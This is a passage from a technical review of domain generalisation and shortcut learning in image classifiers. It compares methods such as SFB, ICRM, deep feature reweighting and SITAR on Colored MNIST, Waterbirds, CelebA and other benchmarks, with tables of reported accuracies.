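SFB fails here only if shape is the stable part and colour the unstable part. If the stable part contains both cues, it can compute their exclusive-or and predict every label, so there is nothing to relearn. SFB would then be useful for a third cue. In the earlier example with 25% label noise and a misleading background, shape and colour together predict the label correctly 75% of the time, so they could supply pseudo-labels for the background, with the same arithmetic as before.

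One of the paper's two synthetic tests shows how much generalisation depends on which features the network builds. Both tests have a stable cue that is right 75% of the time and a second source of information whose relation to the label reverses in the target domain. In the first test, the network receives the second source directly, as it does colour in Colored MNIST. In the other, it receives that source only through its exclusive-or with the stable cue, so the visible cues are no longer complementary.

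| Method | Complementary cues | Non-complementary cues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| SFB without adaptation | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| SFB | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The best possible score is 90% in both cases. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* suggests that the violation may be weak in the target domain, or that some weaker condition is enough. But in the second test, the second visible cue taken alone is independent of the label, so a colour-style predictor fitted to it would learn nothing. It is more likely that the network undid the exclusive-or. The exclusive-or of the two visible cues recovers the hidden source, which is complementary to the stable cue, and the penalty for dependence within a class pushes the network towards it. If so, the test shows that SFB can handle mixed-up inputs, but not that it can work without complementarity.

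### PACS

It is unclear whether anything complementary exists in PACS. Adaptation nevertheless raised SFB's accuracy on all four of its domains.

| Target | ERM | SFB without adaptation | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Paintings | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

Adaptation raises accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points, compared with more than 17 on Colored MNIST. These gains are averages over only five runs, and several are not much larger than the variation between runs, but all are positive. Ordinary pseudo-labelling applied to ERM or IRM was less consistent. It helped slightly on photographs but lowered accuracy on sketches by more than two points.

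### Learning from ten labels

If a few target labels are available, the model can learn what colour means directly. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, proposed a method for this called ACTIR. The predicted log-odds in domain e are

g(x) + M_e · h(x).

The first term is a fixed predictor meant to use only stable cues. The second is a linear correction, in which h contains the unstable cues and the weights M_e are specific to the domain. Training encourages g and h to be independent within each class. Only a linear layer has to change in a new domain, so a few labels can be enough.

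In Colored MNIST, the model mainly needs to learn which label each colour indicates in the new domain. Jiang and Veitch trained on domains with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.3 and tested on one with a flip rate of 0.9. In a sample of ten labelled images from the test domain, there is a more than 99% chance that colour contradicts the label in at least six.

| Method | No target labels | Ten target labels |
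|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% |

MAML, a general method for training networks that adapt quickly, improved more than ACTIR did, but it started well below chance. IRM barely changed, presumably because its representation retained too little colour information for a new linear layer to use. ERM's representation certainly contained colour, so it probably failed to improve because adaptation lasted only 20 training steps.

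ACTIR's settings came from a validation domain with a flip rate of 0.8, where colour is already reversed, so the method used more labelled examples of reversed colour than the ten from the target domain. ACTIR also failed the synthetic test with non-complementary cues, scoring 43.5% without target labels and 64.2% with ten. Jiang and Veitch attribute this to the cues no longer being independent within classes. SFB succeeded on the same data, which suggests that suitable features existed but ACTIR did not find them.

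ACTIR needs a handful of labelled images, while SFB needs many unlabelled ones and a well-calibrated classifier that uses the stable cue. Labels also make it possible to check whether the supposedly stable cue still works, which is impossible from unlabelled images alone.

### Reading the domain from context

A third approach doesn't separate stable from unstable cues at all. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, borrowed it from large language models, which can adapt to the text in front of them without any change to their parameters. In their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), a transformer (the type of network behind those models) receives an image together with earlier images from the same domain:

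1. Pick a training domain at random and draw a sequence of images from it.
2. Predict the label of each image from that image and the ones before it, without showing the network any of their labels.
3. Adjust the network to lower the total error over the sequence.
4. In a new domain, let the images seen so far serve as context for the next prediction.

With no context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as ERM's. As the context grows, it approaches the best predictor for the domain, provided the images reveal the relevant facts about that domain. Gupta and colleagues prove this for the training domains. The extra accuracy over ERM comes from images whose label probabilities differ between domains, such as the green 7 in Colored MNIST.

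They argue that methods based on invariance discard too much, because a cue that is unreliable by itself can become reliable once the context is known. Their analogy is smoking, which does not cause cancer in every case but might do so invariably if one also specified diet, genes and the number of cigarettes. In a simple numerical example, the outcome is

y = α · x₁ + β · (average of x₂ in the domain) + noise.

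The rule is the same in every domain, but a model that receives one example at a time cannot apply it. ERM substitutes the individual value of x₂ for its domain average, and if x₁ and x₂ are correlated, this also distorts the weight ERM gives to x₁. A model that receives enough examples from the domain can estimate the average and find the right weights.

The same is true of the uneven exclusive-or variant. Shape alone is unstable there, but someone who knew from earlier images that the domain was mostly red could classify a new digit shown only in greyscale with 90% accuracy.

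Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image collections. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and each writer is a domain. In Rotated MNIST each angle is a domain, in Camelyon17 each hospital, and in Tiny ImageNet-C each kind of artificial image damage. These are the average accuracies on new domains.

| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
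| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

On the first two datasets, the results fit the theory. ICRM started at about ERM's level and improved with context. For the worst writer in FEMNIST, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 70.6%. The network's attention to earlier images also looked sensible in the examples shown. For a rotated 2, for instance, it attended to other 2s.

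On the other two datasets, ICRM is far ahead of ERM before it sees any context, and on Camelyon17 context slightly reduces its accuracy. Most of its advantage on these datasets must therefore come from how the network was trained. A version of ICRM trained on contexts that mixed all the domains did equally well on them, but about six points worse on FEMNIST with 25 or more context images. ERM can also score higher on Camelyon17 than it did here. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, it reached 90.2% after pretraining on everyday photographs and careful tuning, and SFB scored 90.3%.

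Other methods condense the context into a summary. In *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021) computed a description of the new domain from a few unlabelled images and gave it to the classifier along with each image. ARM, which scored 10.2% on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, works in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues object that a summary can lose a detail from one earlier image that matters for the current one.

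Neither version has a way to determine which cue is reliable. Gupta and colleagues prove that context can work in new domains too, when each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of inputs. Their algorithm finds the two clusters in the unlabelled target images, then labels them by comparing them with the most similar training domain. The labels are correct if the target is more similar to some training domain than to any training domain with its labels swapped.

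The reversed domain of Colored MNIST would fail that test if each cluster were described by its shares of high and red digits.

| | Training, flip rate 0.1 | The same with labels swapped | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 75% high, 90% red | 25% high, 10% red | 75% high, 10% red |
| Label 0 | 25% high, 10% red | 75% high, 90% red | 25% high, 90% red |

The target differs from the real training domain by 80 points in colour, but from the swapped one by only 50 points in shape. The algorithm would therefore match the clusters by colour, give each the wrong label and misclassify 90% of the images. This is the ambiguity from the beginning of the section, in which either shape or colour could have reversed. SFB resolves it by assuming that shape is stable, whereas ICRM has to learn from its training domains how domains vary. It can't learn that colour might reverse if colour is correlated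 with the label in the same direction in both of them.

An unstable cue can still mislead a model that has labelled examples in its context. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that transformers given such examples lost considerable accuracy when the cue matched the labels in the context but was unrelated to the label of the new example. It proposes simulating such mismatches during training.

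### Newer methods without target labels

Research since 2025 has continued to adapt models to unlabelled target images, usually without SFB's explicit division into two cues. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54% higher than the next-best method, DeYO, on Colored MNIST, and 1.37% higher on Waterbirds. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) pursues several adaptations instead of one. That suits Colored MNIST, where unlabelled images support two opposite readings, though one still has to be chosen.

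The method in the second of these papers adapts to Colored MNIST in batches of 64 images. SFB's bias correction would be unreliable on batches this small. Its estimate of how often red images have the label 1 would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, enough to miss the reversal in a fair number of batches unless SFB combined several of them.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested older adaptation methods on three datasets with unstable cues and very few unlabelled target images. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper attributes this to unstable cues producing wrong pseudo-labels, whose errors then spread during training. One example is the fall from 16.4% to 9.9% for ERM with pseudo-labels.

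### Whether using target images is a different problem

One objection to all these methods is that they no longer solve the original problem, because learning from target images first gives them an advantage. This is a fair criticism of comparing SFB's 88.1% directly with IRM's 69.7%. IRM plus pseudo-labels is a better comparison because it uses the same images, and SFB's lead over it on the reversed domain is small.

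The results are just as useful despite this objection. SFB and ICRM need no target images during training, so the same trained model can be used in any number of new domains. A hospital that installs a diagnostic program has plenty of unlabelled scans, and a camera trap soon collects unlabelled pictures. The model's predictions would be worse if it ignored these images to satisfy a stricter definition of the problem.

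SFB adds the assumption that the images used for adaptation come from the same domain as the ones to be classified. If half of the adaptation images had a flip rate of 0.1 and half 0.9, red would mean 1 half the time, and SFB would fall back on shape. A change of domain after adaptation is more harmful. If a model had adapted to reversed colours and the flip rate then returned to 0.1, it would be right only 10% of the time until it adapted again, while a shape-only model would still be right 75% of the time.

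### What is possible with a single image

With only one image from a new domain, there is almost nothing to learn colour's meaning from. Suppose that flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely, and the image shows a high red digit. The cues agree, so the flip rate is 0.1 with probability 70%. The probability that the label is 1 is then

0.7 · 0.964 + 0.3 · 0.25 = 0.75,

exactly what shape alone would give. With 25 images, counting whether the cues mostly agree or mostly conflict identifies the right flip rate 98% of the time. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) found the same pattern in an experiment with simulated domains: sets of inputs identified the domain better than single inputs did, and domains that lay closer together required larger sets.

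For a single image, SFB returns the shape predictor's answer, while ICRM without context predicts roughly as ERM does, which on Colored MNIST means following colour. Even with one image, though, a model can reduce the influence of an unstable cue. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) estimates the direction in which an image's representation varies most when its non-causal features change, and removes that direction before predicting. An estimate from one image is noisy, so the method also keeps a running average over the images already seen. Unlike SFB, it discards the unstable cue instead of relearning it.

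The remaining option is to decide before deployment how far the new domain might differ. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) combines the training data with a causal diagram that marks which relationships may change, and looks for the classifier with the best guarantee across all the domains the diagram allows. If colour's relation to the label can change without limit, the best guaranteed accuracy on Colored MNIST is 75%. Shape alone achieves this in every domain, and no classifier can do better when the colour flip rate is 0.5.

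## How far the result carries over to photographs

In Colored MNIST, every domain contains the same kinds of image, and only the relation between image and label changes. In many photograph collections, a new domain instead contains pictures unlike any in training. Ye, Li and colleagues measured these two kinds of change separately in *OoD-Bench* and tested whether the same methods work for both.

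### New inputs and changed relations

A *diversity shift* comes from features that occur in the training data or in the target but not in both, such as pencil lines when none of the training pictures is a drawing. A *correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels, such as red and green in Colored MNIST. Suppose that z is a feature that does not determine the label, and that p and q are the distributions of the training and target data. For features with separate values, the two measures are

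diversity shift = ½ · Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values of z found in only one of the two, and

correlation shift = ½ · Σ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, summed over values of z found in both.

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare on either side.

With one training domain at flip rate 0.1 and a target at 0.9, half the digits in each domain are red, so colour contributes no diversity shift. Colour's correlation shift is the difference between the flip rates, 0.8. Nobody can list the features of a photograph like this, so Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts by training a network to tell training data from test data, given an image and its label, and comparing how the network's features are distributed in each. On this version of Colored MNIST, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. When they turned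 the test digits blue and left the flip rate at 0.1, they estimated a diversity shift of 0.93 and no correlation shift.

By these estimates, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, Camelyon17, and the camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. Correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST, in a modified version of the face dataset CelebA, and in NICO, which has photographs of animals and vehicles in different settings. The table compares ERM with five of the 15 other methods tested. The first column averages results over the four datasets where diversity shift dominates, and all values are percentages.

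| Method | Diversity shift, average | PACS | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5 | 81.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| DANN | 69.6 | 81.1 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 81.6 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| MMD | 69.7 | 81.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 81.1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 81.8 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |

IRM leads by 30 points on Colored MNIST and by about one point on NICO, but trails slightly on CelebA. Its lead on Colored MNIST also depended on target labels, which Ye and colleagues used to choose the settings for that dataset and CelebA.

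OoD-Bench concludes that no method consistently beats ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift. Its ranking of the methods is less secure, because a method earns a point for any accuracy above ERM's margin of error, however small the difference. MMD earned one on PACS for a lead of 0.2 points, and another on Colored MNIST for an accuracy of 50.7%, about what a network would get by always giving the same answer.

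Success on one kind of shift need not transfer to the other. In PACS, drawing style reveals the domain and has little to do with what the picture shows, so a domain classifier can easily detect it and the network can often do without it. In Colored MNIST, a domain classifier has almost nothing to detect. IRM has difficulty with PACS instead, because photographs and sketches may share too few features for it to compare.

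### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is the most common photographic counterpart of Colored MNIST. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built it in 2019 by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water scenes from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the four training groups:

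| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set, so the background there carries no information about the bird. OoD-Bench did not include Waterbirds, but by its definitions the dataset is close to Colored MNIST. Land and water backgrounds both occur in the training and test sets, so the diversity shift from background type is zero. The correlation shift, calculated from the group sizes, is about 0.35.

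Average accuracy hides the problem because a network that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land would lose only 1.2 points on the training distribution. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, ERM averaged 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training, but reached only 74.9% on its worst group.

The usual CelebA task is to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the unstable cue is gender. Non-blond women make up 44% of the pictures, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Most of the women are not blond, so gender alone never justifies the answer "blond". But the odds of blond hair are about 13 times as high for women as for men, which can change the decision when hair colour is hard to judge. ERM's average accuracy was 95.3%, but its accuracy on the worst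 group was 46.9%.

Both datasets are closer to the cow example than to Colored MNIST in that the bird or the hair determines the label, apart from labelling mistakes. With enough varied data, ERM would therefore not need to rely on the background or on gender.

### Hiding the domain in these photographs

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* tests domain alignment directly on both datasets. Its experiments combine three of the four groups into a labelled source domain and use the remaining minority group as the target. Training also uses a small number of unlabelled target images. The table gives accuracy on the target.

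| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% |
| GroupDRO with labelled target images | 90.6% | 89.3% |

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives extra weight in training to the group with the highest loss. Its scores show that the task is feasible when group labels are available.

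DANN did worse than ERM on both datasets, but the experiment's design made this nearly inevitable. The Waterbirds target has 56 unlabelled images, the same number as the group of waterbirds on land, so every target image has the same label. In the source, only 22% of the birds are waterbirds. If a representation hid the domain perfectly and its classifier made no mistakes on the source, the classifier would call 22% of the target images waterbirds and get the other 78% wrong. The result therefore confirms that aligning domains with different label shares lowers accuracy on the target, but it doesn't show how DANN would do if only the backgrounds had changed.

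### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds pictured on land may have learned nothing useful about birds, or it may represent the bird well but give the background too much weight. To find out which, Kirichenko and colleagues tested trained networks on birds against a plain grey background. They began with networks pretrained on ImageNet and varied how often bird and background matched in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

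| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. In the last row, though, a network trained on grey pictures did about as badly on the full pictures as the one trained with 95% matching, even though it had no chance to learn that water goes with waterbirds. Some of the failure in that row must therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird rather than from a learned correlation, which is the usual explanation.

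These results led to a simple remedy, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR):

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the usual, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the features into a label, and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set of held-out images in which all the groups are equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

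Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last step on ten balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set, scored 91.4% and 88.9%.

This is good evidence that the networks had encoded the reliable cue and that their classifiers had underused it. It strengthens the case against removing information from the representation as a general remedy, since the representation was already mostly adequate. The same approach worked on a coloured version of MNIST, where logistic regression could recover the digits nearly as well as possible from networks that had scored 0% on their worst group.

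DFR requires someone to know that the background is the unstable cue and to label a balanced set accordingly. The new layer is also less accurate when the data have not changed. With groups weighted as in training, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Retraining only the last layer also only partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0% but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training an entire network on the scrambled pictures raised the rate of classification by shape to 81.4%.

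### When the network never learned the reliable cue

The Waterbirds and CelebA results held up when Alavi (2026) reran DFR in *Peel, Don't Whack*, getting 92.2% and 89.9% respectively. A later version of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper describes follow-up work, including a study that found ERM's features highly competitive with those of specialised methods, and a variant of DFR that needs no balanced set for retraining.

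But the pretrained network matters. Alavi trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, after adding four shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. ERM scored 99.2% on data similar to the training data and 0% on the worst group.

Alavi then retrained with edited pictures in which all four shortcuts were random. Retraining the whole network raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer raised it only to 19.0%. DFR with group labels reached 43.6%. The shortcuts had predicted the labels so well that the network learned little about the animals, and no new last layer could make up for that. With a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer on edited pictures scored 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining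 everything.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one designated shortcut, but an ordinary photograph contains many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested networks on images with several shortcuts and found that reducing a network's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another.

In UrbanCars, one of Li and colleagues' datasets, the task is to classify a car's body type. Two unstable cues are correlated with it, the background and a second object in the scene. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* reports 4,000 training images for each body type, so the classes are balanced, unlike those in Waterbirds. Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, targets several shortcuts at once.

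Alavi retested UrbanCars in 2026. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that an earlier network misclassified, eliminated the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy was 20.0% for ERM, 71.2% for Just Train Twice, 86.9% for DFR, and 94.1% when Alavi retrained the network on pictures with both the background and the object replaced.

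The odds arithmetic for complementary cues explains how this can happen without the network learning anything new about the second shortcut. Suppose shape favours the right label by 3 to 1, while colour and stroke thickness each favour some label by 4 to 1. If colour favours the right label and thickness the wrong one, they cancel, and the combined odds are 3 · 4 / 4, or 3 to 1 in favour of the right label. Without colour, the odds fall to 3 to 4 and the prediction becomes wrong.

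Alavi proves a general form of this rule for linear classifiers with complementary cues. In this model, making more shortcuts random never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Not every shortcut has to be made random, because the network is right in every group once the reliable cue outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined.

Alavi tested the rule on photographs by adding a faint watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. The table shows accuracy after retraining with one or both shortcuts randomised.

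| Shortcuts made random | Worst group | Only watermark misleads | Only background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.5% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Background | 93.4% | 93.5% | – |
| Watermark | 85.8% | – | 86.2% |
| Both | 98.2% | – | – |

Each single remedy helped the worst group and harmed the group in which the other shortcut was misleading. In the experiment with cats and dogs, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes went in the predicted direction.

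Some of the interaction remains unexplained. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may reduce reliance on a strong one, but leaves the question for later work. Alavi's basic model does not predict this effect, because a cue's weight in it depends only on that cue's reliability. The model also assumes complementary cues, so it does not cover labels that depend on a combination of cues.

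### Adding noise to suspected shortcuts

Pal and colleagues offer a way to reduce reliance on a shortcut without group labels and without deleting it from the representation. Their method, SITAR, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each image into a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image, with a penalty that encourages each number to capture a separate property.
2. Measure how strongly each number correlates with the label.
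3. Add random noise to the numbers, with the most noise on those that correlate most strongly.
4. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy list and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

On Colored MNIST, one number captured colour, and its correlation with the label was about 0.72. SITAR scored between 69.9% and 71.5% on the reversed colours, whether colour had agreed with the label in 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the training images. Applying equal noise to all the numbers did not help, and neither did an autoencoder that mixed colour with other properties. When colour was uninformative, SITAR scored 68.8% on data like the training data, while ERM scored 74.4%.

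The method assumes that the strongest correlations belong to shortcuts. This is true of Colored MNIST by construction, but it may not hold for a new dataset. The method may work partly because colour is encoded in a single number, while shape is spread over many, each only weakly correlated with the label. It would also add heavy noise to a reliable cue encoded in one number.

If the label is an exclusive-or of shape and colour, though, neither cue correlates with it on its own, so SITAR would add almost no noise to either. If a third, misleading cue were also present, SITAR would add most of the noise to that cue. It might then preserve the two needed cues better than a method that removes whatever reveals the domain. Pal and colleagues did not test such a case.

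On photographs, the quality of the features mattered a great deal. The next table gives worst-group accuracy. In the first two rows, the autoencoder worked on raw pixels and the training set contained no exceptions to the shortcut. In the last two, the autoencoder worked on features from a pretrained network, with the standard training set.

| Training data | ERM | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no exceptions, pixels | 23.9% | 31.0% |
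| CelebA, no exceptions, pixels | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, standard, pretrained | 72.6% | 87.3% |
| CelebA, standard, pretrained | 47.2% | 81.1% |

Pal and colleagues attribute the low Waterbirds score to the background, which is spread across the picture and hard to isolate in a few numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained ERM network, trained on data without exceptions, scored 38.4%, more than SITAR did from pixels, so pretraining may have contributed more than the noise.

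### Generating new backgrounds

Image generators can also make the background an unreliable cue. Yadav and colleagues cut the object out of each training picture and use an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, two of these are water scenes and two are land scenes. The network first learns to give similar representations to pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds. It then learns the labels, initially with equal weight on each group and later with GroupDRO.

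| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| DFR | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The task is to tell cats from dogs in MetaShift, and foxes from wolves in this version of NICO++. In MetaShift's training images, cats are mostly indoors and dogs outdoors. The new method clearly beats last-layer retraining only on MetaShift. On Waterbirds and NICO++, its lead is smaller than the variation between runs.

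Pairing the pictures helped. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, even though the generated pictures stayed in the training set. Yadav and colleagues also used smaller learning steps in the earlier layers than in the last one, to preserve what the network had learned from the pairs. Without this difference, accuracy fell further, to 85.8%.

Like DFR, the method requires someone to name the shortcut in advance, here by writing prompts for land and water. Alavi tried to automate that step by having language and vision models propose shortcuts from a network's mistakes. This scored 80.0% on Waterbirds with generated edits and 93.5% when the system could choose from a library of exact edits. Across datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits switched the type of background. Bad edits can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the version with watermarks, when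 only the background was random, replacing the bird itself in 5% of the edited pictures without changing the label lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### How much comes from pretraining

The best scores on photograph benchmarks have risen sharply since the original DomainBed study, mainly in systems that start from CLIP or a similar model. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much of this progress comes from better training on the source domains. They gave each picture an alignment score, which measures how closely a CLIP model, before any further training, matches the picture to a caption containing the right label.

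They dropped pictures scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to climb. They divided only the test pictures, and each method trained on the full source domains as usual. The table shows averages over five DomainBed datasets.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
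| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood keeps the network close to its pretrained state while training on the new task. It beat ERM by more than ten points on both halves, so its gains are not limited to pictures the original model already matched well. CORAL, which aligns the source domains, did slightly worse than ERM on both halves.

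Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and largely fail to learn new general features. In the bottom row, however, accuracy was 15 points lower on the poorly aligned pictures even with labelled examples from the target domain, so these pictures are harder in themselves, often because the object is small. Roughly half of CLIPood's drop of almost 28 points may therefore reflect this difficulty and not a failure to generalise.

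PACS is a particularly weak test of new learning. On its well-aligned pictures, the pretrained model scored 98.5% without further training, and CLIPood scored 97.7%. A high score on PACS may therefore show only that the pretrained model could already recognise a dog in a painting.

### Whether the unstable cue is ever needed

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the usual evaluation shows whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it uses relevant features. The evaluation is even less informative about the use of complementary or synergistic cues. If the right answer never requires the unstable cue, destroying that cue does not lower a method's benchmark score.

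| Benchmark | What determines the label | Is the unstable cue needed? |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | The object | No |
| Waterbirds | The bird | No |
| CelebA | The hair | No |
| UrbanCars | The car | No |
| Colored MNIST | Shape, with random label flips | No, but it can raise accuracy |
| ImageNet-9, original pictures | The object | Sometimes helpful |
| Color-Fruit | Shape and colour | Yes |

ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a model's last layer partly on pictures with shuffled backgrounds, accuracy on the original pictures fell slightly. They attribute the drop to the background being relevant in those original pictures.

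The loss in accuracy is larger on Alavi's cats and dogs. In the simple theory, once all the shortcuts that mislead in a group of pictures are random, making the others random should not affect accuracy on that group. But accuracy on such groups fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last shortcut became random. The loss came from pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the model had used the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer.

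The clearest test of a cue the task needs is in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, by Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues. In their Color-Fruit dataset, a network has to name both the fruit and its colour. Each of five types of fruit has only one colour in training, and the test adds new combinations. A network that kept shape and guessed among the five colours would be right about 20% of the time, so losing colour would lower the score.

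An ordinary network named 100% of the familiar combinations correctly but only 2.9% of the new ones, below the 4% expected by chance. To improve accuracy on the new combinations, Saranrittichai and colleagues added an artificial dataset of 50 shapes in 12 colours, with all combinations present. They gave shape, colour and three other properties separate parts of the representation, and specified which part should predict the fruit and which its colour. They also prevented the fruit pictures from changing the representation.

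Accuracy on new combinations rose to 40.7%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell to 95.5%. With the same extra data but a single shared representation, the network got only 0.7% of the new combinations right, so the improvement depended on the separation. The separation was incomplete, however, because in a similar test with ten animal shapes in ten colours, a simple classifier could still identify the animal from the "colour" part 46% of the time. On photographs of clothes, accuracy on new combinations rose from 1.8% to 17.0%, but accuracy on familiar ones fell from 92.7% to 32.7%.

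Color-Fruit can therefore detect a missing cue, but it doesn't test whether a network can combine cues, because shape gives one half of the answer and colour the other. A task with synergy would be to judge whether bananas and limes are at their best. Bananas should be yellow and limes green, so neither the fruit nor the colour is enough alone. If one market sold mostly green fruit and another mostly yellow, a method that discarded colour to hide the market would lose information it needed for this task. None of the photograph benchmarks above would reveal that mistake.
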